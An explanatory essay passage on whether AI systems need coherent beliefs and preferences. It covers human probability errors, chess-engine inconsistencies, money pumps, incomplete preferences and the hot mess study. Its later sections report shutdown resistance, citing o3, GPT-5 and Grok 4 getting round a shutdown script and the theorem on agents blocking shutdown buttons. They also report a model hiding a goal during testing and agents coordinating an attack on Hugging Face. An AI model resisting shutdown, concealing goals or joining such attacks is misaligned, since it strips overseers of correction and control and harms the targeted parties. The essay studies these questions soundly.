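But a model can pass the test without knowing anything about the world. In Dragonevskiy's own example, a consistent believer in a flat Earth is safe from every logical bet. A model that answers 0.5 to everything is also safe. He says that coherence is necessary but not sufficient for knowledge, and that his definition covers only the part of understanding that concerns inference. Yet the model that always answers 0.5 has shown no grasp of any inference, so his definition seems too loose even for that part.

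The test can also be too strict. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was almost perfectly coherent about capitals, but its median sure loss was 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. Dragonevskiy concludes that the model understands "capital of" but not "higher than". A simpler explanation is that the model hasn't learned how high the mountains are and guesses differently each time, which it could do even if it understood "higher than".

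Low sure losses can be misleading when comparing models, because a model that is certain of everything can easily be coherent on most of these tests. Dragonevskiy found that, for every kind of question, at least nine in ten of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers were about as extreme as 0.95 or 0.05, even though some questions concerned invented people and things. Part of what looks like better coherence in larger models may therefore be overconfidence. SmolLM3, from a different developer, gave confident answers about real things and much less confident ones about invented things.

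### Whether consistency improves a model

BeliefBank and ConCoRD made models' answers more consistent and more accurate, but both systems used information from outside the model. Accuracy usually improves less when researchers add less information. Kassner and colleagues note that earlier attempts to train models to be consistent brought little or no gain in accuracy, and the forecasting program that changed its answers to remove inconsistencies did not reliably become more accurate. Dragonevskiy also moved an untrained model's answers to the nearest coherent ones. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on claims paired with their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on claims paired with rewordings.

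The results in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) suggest that consistency helps more when the rules exclude most possible answers. The paper applied the semantic loss to 18 tasks, using neural networks that were not language models. With correct rules, average accuracy rose by at most 2 points on a 100-point scale, but it rose by 11 to 15 points on sudoku. Nearly every way of filling in a sudoku grid breaks the rules, so obeying them leaves the network with far fewer possible answers, whereas the rule that rain and no rain can't both happen doesn't help a network predict which is more likely.

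A model can also become more accurate without becoming more consistent, at least when the improvement comes from a narrow set of facts. In another BeliefBank experiment, Kassner and colleagues gave Macaw a random selection of its earlier answers about an animal before asking a new question. Its F1 score rose from 69.3 to 77.8, but its consistency stayed at about 72%. In Dragonevskiy's control runs, training on true answers raised factual accuracy from 55% to 83%, but the sure loss on chains of comparisons also rose, from 0.004 to 0.020.

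These experiments used small or old models, so they cannot settle the question for the most capable ones. They suggest that consistency is most useful when it passes information from one belief to another. The model that Hase and colleagues edited had the right new fact about Grace Stone Coates and would have given a better answer about her occupation if it had used that fact. Forcing two guesses to agree is much less useful when neither is based on evidence.

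## Inconsistency in humans and in superhuman chess engines

If clearly competent people or machines are inconsistent, then competence does not require strict consistency. Humans and chess engines are good test cases because most definitions of general intelligence use humans as the standard, and chess engines play far better than any human. But the inference holds only if the inconsistency is real and not a product of how someone asked the question. It also matters whether the inconsistency affects the things the person or machine is good at.

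### The conjunction fallacy

The best-known evidence about humans is the *conjunction fallacy*, which means judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described an invented woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability, including these:

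- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is active in the feminist movement.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the combined statement cannot be more probable than "Linda is a bank teller".

The participants were undergraduates with no training in statistics, graduate and medical students who had taken at least one course, and doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced ones. They also judged a man called Bill, who sounds like an accountant but not like a jazz player. Some lists contained both the combined statement and its parts, and others contained only one or the other. The three groups, two characters and two kinds of list gave 12 comparisons, and in all of them the combined statement ranked above its less likely part.

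*Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* reports that 85% of people picked the combined statement when they saw only the two statements about the bank and had to pick the more probable one. *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* reports that 82% still made the error when they rated each statement from 1 to 9. The combined statement got 5.6 and "bank teller" 3.5.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge how well a statement fits the description instead of how probable it is. Linda sounds like a feminist, so a statement that adds feminism fits her better, even though it is less likely to be true.

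### What people take "probable" to mean

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that many of these people made no mistake. "Probable" has everyday meanings such as "plausible", and a feminist bank teller may well be the more plausible story. On the mathematical reading, the description of Linda is irrelevant to the comparison, because the rule holds whatever Linda is like. But listeners normally assume they were given the description for a reason, so they look for a reading on which it matters.

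To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 of them broke the rule. The students then explained the task to an imaginary person who did not know the German word for "probability". Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases of the word were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had broken the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase. The study was small, and because the students paraphrased the word after answering, some may have been describing what they had just done. Both sides accept that far fewer people break the rule when the question asks for frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. They disagree about whether the new wording makes the question clearer or the reasoning easier.

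People might also read "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist". The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* argues that this cannot explain the results of a forecasting version of the test. One group judged how likely a breakdown in diplomatic relations was, and another judged how likely an invasion and a breakdown were together. Since each group saw only one statement, nobody could have read the shorter one as "a breakdown but no invasion".

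Another of Tversky and Kahneman's tests did not use the word "probable". They asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median estimate was 13.4. Other students estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and their median was 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

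In both tests, however, different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted herself. The tests resemble asking a language model related questions in separate chats. The 85% figure therefore probably overstates how often people contradict themselves, but the evidence for human incoherence does not depend on the Linda problem.

### Options that add up to more than 1

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *support theory* concerns people's numerical probabilities. As Li and colleagues summarise it in their study of Jev, the theory predicts that people's probabilities for a claim and its opposite add up to about 1, but that their probabilities for three or more exclusive options add up to more than 1, even when the options cover every possibility. The theory holds that people compare how much support comes to mind for each side:

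judged probability of A = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for the alternative)

Suppose three equally strong candidates are running for mayor, each with a support of 1. Someone judging one candidate's chances compares her with "somebody else wins", which should have a support of 2 but may get only 1.5 from people who lump the two rivals together. The candidate then gets a probability of 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4 and "somebody else" gets 0.6, which add up to 1. But judging all three candidates this way gives each of them 0.4, for a total of 1.2 instead of 1.

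Fintan Costello and Paul Watts explain such results without giving up the idea that people reason by probability theory. On their account, a person's underlying probabilities are coherent, and she estimates them by recalling examples, but she misreads each example with some probability *d*. If the true share of wet days in her memory is *P*, her average answer is:

*P* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *P*) × *d* = (1 − 2*d*) × *P* + *d*

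With *d* = 0.1, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and a probability of 0.1 becomes 0.18. The errors cancel out, so the two still add up to 1. But three equally likely options become about 0.37 each and add up to 1.1.

If every answer were equally noisy, "feminist bank teller" would be rated more probable than "bank teller" at most about half the time, far less than 85%. The account therefore depends on the assumption that combined claims are noisier. For example, if the underlying probabilities are 0.05 for "bank teller" and 0.04 for "feminist bank teller", setting *d* to 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second gives average answers of 0.14 and 0.22, which are in the wrong order.

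A rival account, the *Bayesian sampler*, holds that people read their memories correctly but allow for having only a few of them. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, give its formula:

average answer = (*N* × *P* + *β*) ÷ (*N* + 2*β*)

*N* is the number of examples recalled, and *β* is the strength of a prior belief that pulls answers towards the middle. With eight examples and *β* = 1, the formula gives 0.8 × *P* + 0.1, the same result as noise with *d* = 0.1. But in this case the pull towards the middle is sensible, because remembering eight wet days out of eight does not show that it always rains.

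If either account is right, someone who thinks competence requires coherence could reply that people *are* coherent underneath and only their answers are not. A study of the 2020 US presidential election makes this harder to defend. Shortly before the vote, Huang and colleagues asked 1,451 Americans how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden were to win various states and combinations of states. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) analysed the answers of 553 of them in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*. When the probabilities a person gave to Trump and to Biden winning the same state were added together, the total was off from 1 by 0.248 on average, even though the questions came close together.

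Two states can have four combinations of winners, and the total of people's probabilities for the four differed from 1 by 1.25 on average. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have had a total of 2, which is off by only 1. Noise or a cautious prior can't easily explain errors this large, because either one can pull an average answer only as far as 50%. Imannezhad and colleagues suspect that human errors have several causes, perhaps including rules of thumb that fit no single theory.

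### Language models compared with people

Zhu and Griffiths tested whether language models make the same kind of errors, using GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. They took 24 pairs of events, such as rainy weather and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025, and asked for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and so on. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as these two:

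- A + B − "A and B" − "A or B"
- A + "B but not A" − "A or B"

If every answer shifts towards the middle as the formulas above describe, the errors cancel in the upper sum, which adds two answers and subtracts two, but one error is left over in the lower sum. People's answers fit this pattern: their upper sums are close to zero and their lower sums are above it. The excess is about twice as large in sums with two more additions than subtractions. All four models showed the same pattern. All were incoherent, though the larger ones were less so.

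Zhu and Griffiths suggest that training a model to predict the next word may amount to the kind of inference the Bayesian sampler describes. The resemblance is weak evidence for this because, as they point out, a forecaster who answered 0.5 to every question would produce the same pattern of sums. They also acknowledge that their results cannot distinguish the Bayesian sampler from the noise account.

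More recent models look less human. Imannezhad and colleagues asked GPT-5 the election questions in 553 sessions, each with a persona matching one participant's age, gender, education and state. They told the model to give its first impression and to answer as if nobody knew the result.

| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the total for two candidates in one state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
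| Average error in the total for four combinations of winners | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| "A and B" rated above A or above B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A or B" rated below A or below B | 57.5% | 18.7% |

People and GPT-5 also made different kinds of errors. When people rated "A and B" too high, they rated it above *both* A and B in 37% of cases, compared with 0.5% for GPT-5.

The first row makes GPT-5 look more consistent than it is. GPT-5 could see its last seven answers, and the six questions about single states came first, so it could always see its answer about Trump in Ohio when it answered about Biden in Ohio. It may have subtracted the first answer from 100%. People also had the questions close together, but they did not subtract. GPT-5 could no longer see its answers about single states when it reached most of the combined questions, and it got nearly a fifth of the comparisons wrong. Knowing the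 election result does not explain its advantage over people, because it made even fewer errors about the 2028 election. The study covers only elections, and other kinds of question might give different results.

Jev's probabilities for three exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average, which also resembles what support theory predicts for people. Li and colleagues found no such excess in the language model Qwen3.8-27B. Support theory also predicts that people will find an event more likely when someone lists the ways it could happen, but neither system showed that effect.

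GPT-5 was much more coherent than people about elections, yet it scored only 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, which is based on a well-educated adult. If that scale is even roughly right, people are more broadly competent than GPT-5 despite being less coherent.

### Chess engines that misjudge a rotated board

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for ways to find mistakes in systems whose answers no human can verify. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that rates each position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). A grandmaster could not say whether a rating of 0.31 is right, but anyone who knows the rules can see that some positions must have equal ratings. For example, only pawn moves and castling depend on the board's orientation, so rotating a position with no pawns or castling rights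 should not change its rating.

| What Fluri and colleagues did | Positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or mirrored a board without pawns | 200,000 artificial | 20.2% | 0.6% |
| Played the move Leela recommended | 400,000 from master games | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| Played the only legal move | 400,000 from master games | 6.3% | 0.05% |
| Swapped White's and Black's positions | 400,000 from master games | 0.4% | 0.01% |

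A difference of 0.05 is small, equal to 2.5 percentage points in the chance of winning if the chance of a draw stays the same. The 20.2% figure is also based on the largest difference among several versions of each board, so Leela has several chances to fail on each board. Some change after a recommended move is normal, since a game becomes less uncertain as it goes on.

The worst cases are real errors, though. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After Black played the move Leela recommended, Leela gave Black a 0% chance, because the move was a blunder that let White go for checkmate.

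Failures became less common, but only slowly, as Leela searched further ahead. With eight times as much search, failures after recommended moves fell by a factor of 3 for differences above 0.05 and about 6.6 for those above 0.25. At the slower rate, seen for differences above 0.05, a tenfold reduction would take about 80 times as much search.

Fluri and colleagues also searched for inconsistent ratings with a program that bred new positions from the ones Leela had rated least consistently. It found ratings that differed by more than 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of positions, compared with 0.05% of random positions. It found fewer small differences than random sampling did, because it searched for large ones.

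Engines of equal strength can differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues adjusted two versions of another engine, Stockfish, until each played about as well as Leela. One version rates positions with a neural network and the other with rules written by chess experts. When White and Black swapped positions, the ratings differed by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of cases for the neural network and 1.4% for the handwritten rules. The version with handwritten rules needed about 50 times as much search to play equally well, and the extra search seems to be what made it more consistent. (Stockfish's figures are not comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish is quicker to call a position completely won.)

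### Why a strong engine can survive its errors

Leela can win despite these errors mainly because large ones are rare in actual play. Boards without pawns are unusual in master games, and swapping White and Black in positions from real games changed the rating by more than 0.25 in only about 1 in 10,000 cases. If errors were spread evenly, a player who made 40 moves per game would meet one about every 250 games. Differences of that size after a recommended move are more common. They occur in 0.2% of cases, which would be about one game in 13.

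An engine can badly misjudge a position and still win. If it overrates all the moves by the same amount, it will still choose the best one. It also rates the new position after every move, so it can often recover from an earlier error. A human opponent can't exploit an error that she doesn't know about.

That protection disappears when an opponent can look for errors in advance, so an inconsistency that does little harm in ordinary use can become a serious weakness. Fluri and colleagues cite studies in which simple strategies, designed to exploit one particular program, beat superhuman programs at the board game Go. Those opponents resemble the bettor in the Dutch book theorem.

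### What the two cases allow

Chess is a poor model of general intelligence. Leela only plays chess, and a mistake in one game has no effect on the next, whereas a person or a general-purpose machine may use a false belief in many tasks. Leela also probably lacks beliefs in any rich sense. It uses its ratings to choose moves, but it cannot consider whether two boards are equivalent, notice that it has rated them differently, and revise the ratings. The chess results therefore show that a system can be superhuman at a task while giving incompatible ratings within that task, but not that a thinker with contradictory beliefs could be competent at everything a human can do.

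The human evidence fills part of that gap, because people have both beliefs and a wide range of abilities. Even doctoral students who had studied probability for years ranked the statements about Linda and Bill in an order that probability theory rules out. If general intelligence means what humans have, it cannot require perfect coherence. This fits Cherniak's view that a thinker needs only minimal consistency.

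But neither case suggests that consistency doesn't matter. People who get the Linda problem wrong don't usually act on plain contradictions, such as a shop being both open and closed. When Leela evaluated positions without searching ahead, its evaluation changed by more than 0.25 after 11.2% of its recommended moves, compared with 0.2% at its usual setting, and it also played worse. Search improves both its play and its consistency, so this doesn't show that inconsistency made it weaker, but nobody has found a strong engine that inconsistent.

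How much inconsistency is tolerable also depends on the task. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after making some of their criminal records worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model had refused bail at first but granted it when shown the worse record. Errors of this kind in one case out of 20 might be tolerable in a chess engine, but they would not be in a court.

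## Whether an inconsistent agent can be safe or useful

Inconsistency matters more when a system acts on its own answers instead of handing them to a person. AI researchers call such a system an *agent*. It might book trips, repair software or run part of a factory. Some researchers expect highly capable agents to be consistent, which would make them dangerous if they had the wrong goals. Others expect them to stay erratic and cause accidents. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "incoherent" can refer to an agent's beliefs, its preferences or its behaviour.

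An AI travel agent has inconsistent beliefs if it gives a probability of 0.6 to rain in Bergen and 0.6 to no rain. Its preferences are inconsistent if it prefers Bergen to Oslo, Tromsø to Bergen, and Oslo to Tromsø. Its behaviour is erratic if it books Bergen for one customer and Tromsø for another who made the same request.

An agent with circular preferences could still make the same choices every day, and an erratic agent may have nothing wrong with its beliefs or preferences. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent may give different answers without any such fault, because the question is ambiguous or because the agent is indifferent between the options. They cite a study that made models choose which country's citizens to save and found that the models favoured some countries. When other researchers added a neutral option,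 GPT-4o chose it every time.

### Money pumps

The best-known argument about inconsistent preferences is the *money pump*. Suppose the travel agent holds a booking for Oslo and will pay 10 kroner to exchange any trip for one it prefers. It pays 10 kroner to switch to Bergen, another 10 to switch to Tromsø, and another 10 to switch back to Oslo. It now has its original trip and 30 kroner less, and it would make the same trades again. This resembles a Dutch book, but it exploits the agent's preferences rather than its probabilities.

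In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used this kind of loss to predict how advanced AI would behave. In Riley Harris's summary, AI will maximise expected utility because otherwise it could accept a series of trades that guarantee a loss. An agent maximises expected utility if it acts as though it gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has similarly argued that sufficiently capable agents will look coherent to us, because if we could spot a way to exploit such an agent, it could probably spot it too and change its behaviour.

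Writers in this debate call an agent "coherent" if its preferences fit together in this way. The prediction matters for safety because an agent that maximises almost any goal can usually achieve more of that goal while it is running, so it has a reason to resist being switched off.

### How agents can avoid exploitation

An agent that looks ahead can escape the simple pump, at least if the offers stop once it declines one. The travel agent pays 10 kroner to switch from Oslo to Bergen. When someone then offers it Tromsø for Bergen, it knows that accepting would lead it to pay again to switch from Tromsø to Oslo. It prefers Bergen to Oslo, so it declines and keeps a trip it prefers to the original one. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps that work on agents who look ahead, so foresight doesn't always protect an agent with circular preferences.

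Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects the whole argument. Harris lists three claims that would let us predict how AI will behave, all of which Bales thinks are false:

1. AI will avoid exploitation.
2. Avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility.
3. We can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility.

There are good reasons to doubt each of these claims. An agent that could lose money to a trader may never meet one, and finding and removing every weakness might cost it more than the occasional loss. People have circular preferences too, and they seldom go bankrupt because of them. The third claim is doubtful because an agent can maximise expected utility whatever it values. A travel agent that valued only trips to Tromsø would maximise expected utility by sending every customer there.

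The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the second claim. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent maximises expected utility if its preferences satisfy certain axioms. One axiom forbids circular preferences, and another, *completeness*, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent can violate completeness without ever being exploited.

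Suppose the travel agent has no preference between Oslo and Bergen, even when the Oslo trip includes a free breakfast. It isn't exactly indifferent between the two cities, because then the breakfast would make it prefer Oslo. It does prefer Oslo with breakfast to Oslo without. A trader could offer it Bergen in exchange for Oslo with breakfast, and then Oslo without breakfast in exchange for Bergen. The agent has no objection to either swap, but after both it has the same Oslo trip without the breakfast.

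Thornley's solution is a rule that the agent never chooses an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule may swap Oslo with breakfast for Bergen, but will then refuse Oslo without breakfast, so it avoids the loss even though its preferences still have a gap.

The rule requires the agent to remember which options it has turned down, and each refusal rules out some later choices. After a long enough history, the agent might behave much like one with complete preferences. Even so, Thornley's example shows that an agent can avoid exploitation without having complete preferences. The example does not help an agent whose preferences run in a circle, because those preferences are contradictory rather than merely incomplete.

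### Using gaps in preferences for safety

Thornley thinks that gaps could make agents safer. His reasons start from a theorem about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. He proved that, under some fairly standard assumptions, the agent will interfere with the button if it prefers running to being off, or the reverse, and cares only about what happens afterwards, not about interfering as such. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains and criticises the theorem. Say the chance of shutdown is 10% if the agent blocks the button, 50% if it leaves the button alone, and 90% if it presses the button itself. If running is worth 100 to the agent and being off is worth 0, these options are worth 90, 50 and 10, so it blocks the button. If it would rather be off, it presses the button.

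Thornley therefore proposes to build agents that have no preference between a shorter and a longer run. Indifference would not be enough. Suppose an agent were indifferent between one coin in a short game and one coin in a long game. Since it prefers two coins to one in a long game, it would also prefer two coins in a long game to one in a short game, and would have a reason to prolong the game. If the agent instead has a gap in its preferences between the short and long games, an extra coin doesn't have to create a preference.

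Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents like this in small grid games, where the agents collect coins and can reach a button that delays the end of the game. The training rewarded them for choosing each possible game length equally often and for collecting as many coins as they could in whatever time they had. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad objects that this can make an agent much worse at its job. Suppose it can collect 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent would play the long game and collect 100, while one that chose each length half the time would average 50.5. The loss grows without limit as we add coins to the long game. As a share of what the ordinary agent collects, the loss stays below half with two possible lengths, but it can approach nine tenths with ten. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that he will be richer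 if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

An overseer might also be unhappy with an agent that delays its own shutdown half the time. The delay could do harm even though the agent isn't pursuing a plan to survive.

Thorstad doubts that the sacrifice is necessary, because Thornley's theorem leaves out what happens when people ask an agent to shut down. A request is evidence that something will go badly wrong if the agent carries on, and an agent that respects people's wishes would also mind ignoring it. He compares such an agent to his dog, who would rather eat the disgusting things he finds on walks but drops them when told to. This is reassuring only if we can build agents that care enough about shutdown requests. Thorstad doesn't claim that anyone has shown we can, but he argues that those who expect catastrophe have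 to defend the assumption that such agents can't be built.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also defends incomplete preferences. One of its requirements is that an AI's preferences about shutdown and its other preferences should not depend on each other.

### The hot mess hypothesis

Money pump arguments are about what an ideal agent would do. The researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested in 2023 that real agents become less coherent as they become more intelligent. He called this the hot mess theory. If it is true of AI, a very capable system that goes wrong may do a series of unrelated foolish things instead of skillfully pursuing a bad goal.

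Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this idea, with Sohl-Dickstein among them. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. They define *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance:

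error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

A score of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means that its mistakes are entirely random. For programming tasks, where a model's code either passes a test or fails it, the calculation is short. Give each pass a 1 and each failure a 0:

| Share of attempts that pass the test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
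|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

For a single test, error-incoherence equals the share of attempts that pass. For a set of tests, it is the total variance divided by the total error. On multiple-choice questions, the paper mainly uses a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The version based on squared errors gave similar results.

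The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), real software repairs (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. Each model attempted each question or repair at least 30 times. In one extreme case, when asked a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt.

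The clearest result is that a larger share of models' error was random on questions where they reasoned for longer and on repairs where they took more actions. Those questions are also harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared each model's attempts at the same question, dividing them into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was considerably higher in the half with more reasoning. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

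Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. The random share of their remaining errors fell with model size on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. Llama 3 did not show the rise on the hardest general knowledge questions.

Hägele and colleagues also trained very small networks, with up to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they improved faster at identifying the lowest point than at reaching it reliably.

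In Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey, four people listed 60 AI models, living things, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, defined as how well a single fixed goal could explain their behaviour. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. No one knew the hypothesis or ranked the list both ways, which is good design, but eleven raters are very few. This definition of coherence also favours simple things. A thermostat pursues a single goal more plainly than Google does, but that has little to do with which of them could do more damage if it turned against us.

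In a post about the study, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They add that developers could still train an AI to consistently pursue a badly chosen goal.

### Criticisms of the study and Sohl-Dickstein's replies

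The online critique *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that a model with tiny errors can count as highly incoherent. For example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is hardly ever wrong, but almost all of its error is random. The same is true of the model in the table that passes 99% of the time.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that error-incoherence is meant to describe what errors look like, not how often they happen. He added that he would much prefer a model whose errors were mostly random, because any wrong goal it pursued would not stay the same over time or between copies. That is reasonable if the errors are about which goal to pursue, but a random error in a science exam doesn't show that the model's goals are unstable.

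Other critics blamed the difficulty of the tasks. Everyone makes more mistakes on hard tasks, so the random share of errors should rise unless consistent misbehaviour rises too. Comparing attempts at the same question deals with part of this objection. But a long chain of reasoning may make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one does, and that could be due to the question rather than the model. The link between longer reasoning and more random errors is well supported, but the study doesn't establish that longer reasoning causes them.

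According to the critique, the results on model size on balance count against the hypothesis. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how the experiments are weighted, and that larger models' errors are not *consistently* less random. This is a fair description of the data, but a much weaker claim than that intelligence brings incoherence.

The most important criticism for safety is that the study provides little evidence about goals. A network that fails to imitate an algorithm lacks ability, and its bias is no evidence that it has a different goal. A model with a hidden goal might also behave perfectly while researchers are testing it. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody intended. But that bias would appear only once the model stopped pretending. During the test, researchers would have no harmful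 behaviour to measure, and the model's few ordinary mistakes could be entirely random.

He also defended extrapolating from small models, since their error rates have often predicted those of much larger ones, and he trusts measurements more than thought experiments. But those successful predictions were of total error. The share of error that is random may not follow an equally steady trend, since the results on how it changes with model size are mixed.

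Sohl-Dickstein accepted that the original post about the study was sloppy, and revised it. Another reply on behalf of the study conceded that the name "coherence" had confused readers, because the measure leaves out other kinds of coherence, such as whether a model's errors within a single attempt point in the same direction.

Randomness isn't always a fault, either. The best way to play rock, paper, scissors is to choose at random. One of Cullen's agents would also vary a lot from one run to the next, because its training rewards variation.

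Graham and colleagues report that most of the usual measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the study's own data. Both trends can occur together. If a model's pass rate rises from 70% to 99%, the chance that two of its attempts have the same result rises from 58% to 98%, even if its error-incoherence also rises.

They then tried to measure contradictions that are hard to excuse. They wrote 175 short questions with clear or high-stakes answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. They scored the spread of positions with the formula for semantic entropy, but counted positions instead of groups of answers with the same meaning.

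Raising *e* to the power of this score gives roughly the number of positions the model holds. If 18 answers take one position and 2 take another, the score is 0.33, or about 1.4 positions. The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions. All 20 answers agreed on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

Models that researchers had trained on a narrow bad habit were much less consistent. One trained to write insecure code held about 2.4 positions per question. Another, trained on facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, often answered as Hitler when asked "Who are you?" and was just as likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" Safety researchers use such models as stand-ins for an AI with bad goals, but a model that confuses itself with its user is a poor substitute for an AI that follows a plan. Mixing ordinary data into the training restored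 consistency in the models where Graham and colleagues tried it.

The questions may make the ordinary models look better than they are, because developers train those models to give the expected answers. Still, the results suggest that the best models are fairly coherent when the question is clear and the stakes are high.

Misbehaviour outside the laboratory can also be well organised. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from the AI evaluation group METR, describes how OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face over several days in July 2026. Like people, agents evidently don't need perfectly consistent beliefs or preferences to take part in something sustained and harmful.

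### When people can rely on an inconsistent system

Inconsistency does the least harm when answers are easy to check. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem on only one attempt in ten, but tests can reliably identify a correct solution. In 30 independent attempts, the model has a 96% chance of producing at least one correct solution. The variation is useful because a model that repeated the same wrong solution 30 times would never solve the problem.

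If nobody can check the answers, averaging them may help. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, to about one thirty-second with 32 answers, but didn't change the bias. Taking a majority vote can even lower accuracy. The majority of five independent answers to a yes-or-no question is right 84% of the time if the model answers correctly 70% of the time, but only 32% of the time if the model answers correctly 40% of the time.

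A system can also decline to act when its answers disagree. If each answer to a yes-or-no question has a 90% chance of being right, and the system acts only when five independent answers match, it will act correctly 59% of the time, act wrongly once in 100,000 times, and pass the remaining 41% of cases to a person. In practice the benefit is smaller, because a model's answers are not independent. Wu and colleagues found that a model can give the same wrong answer to an exam question every time.

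None of these methods works well when an action is irreversible. An agent can draft an email five times and send the best one, but it can't delete a customer's database five times and average the results. Hägele and colleagues also note that random errors usually build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. An erratic agent may therefore be safe enough to draft a plan but not to carry it out.

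Inconsistency is also hard to tolerate when decisions depend on wording. For example, a bank that used an inconsistent system to approve loans might treat identical customers differently because clerks phrased their requests differently. Averaging over several wordings would make the decisions more consistent, but if each wording pushes the answer in a particular direction, the result still depends on which wordings the bank includes.

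The problem is worst in safety tests, because a developer may release a model on the strength of a single favourable result. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the script and carried on in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5. Thorstad reports that Grok 4 was much more stubborn:

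| Instruction to Grok 4 | Runs in which it resisted |
|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown | 72% |
| Comply even if this interrupts the task | 67% |
| Put shutdown above every other instruction | 2% |

These instructions differ slightly in meaning, so the differences in results are not due only to sensitivity to wording. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to let the shutdown happen, so much of the resistance may have come from confusion about which instruction took priority. But a tester who used only the last instruction in the table would have concluded that Grok 4 almost never resists shutdown, and users will not always phrase their instructions so carefully.

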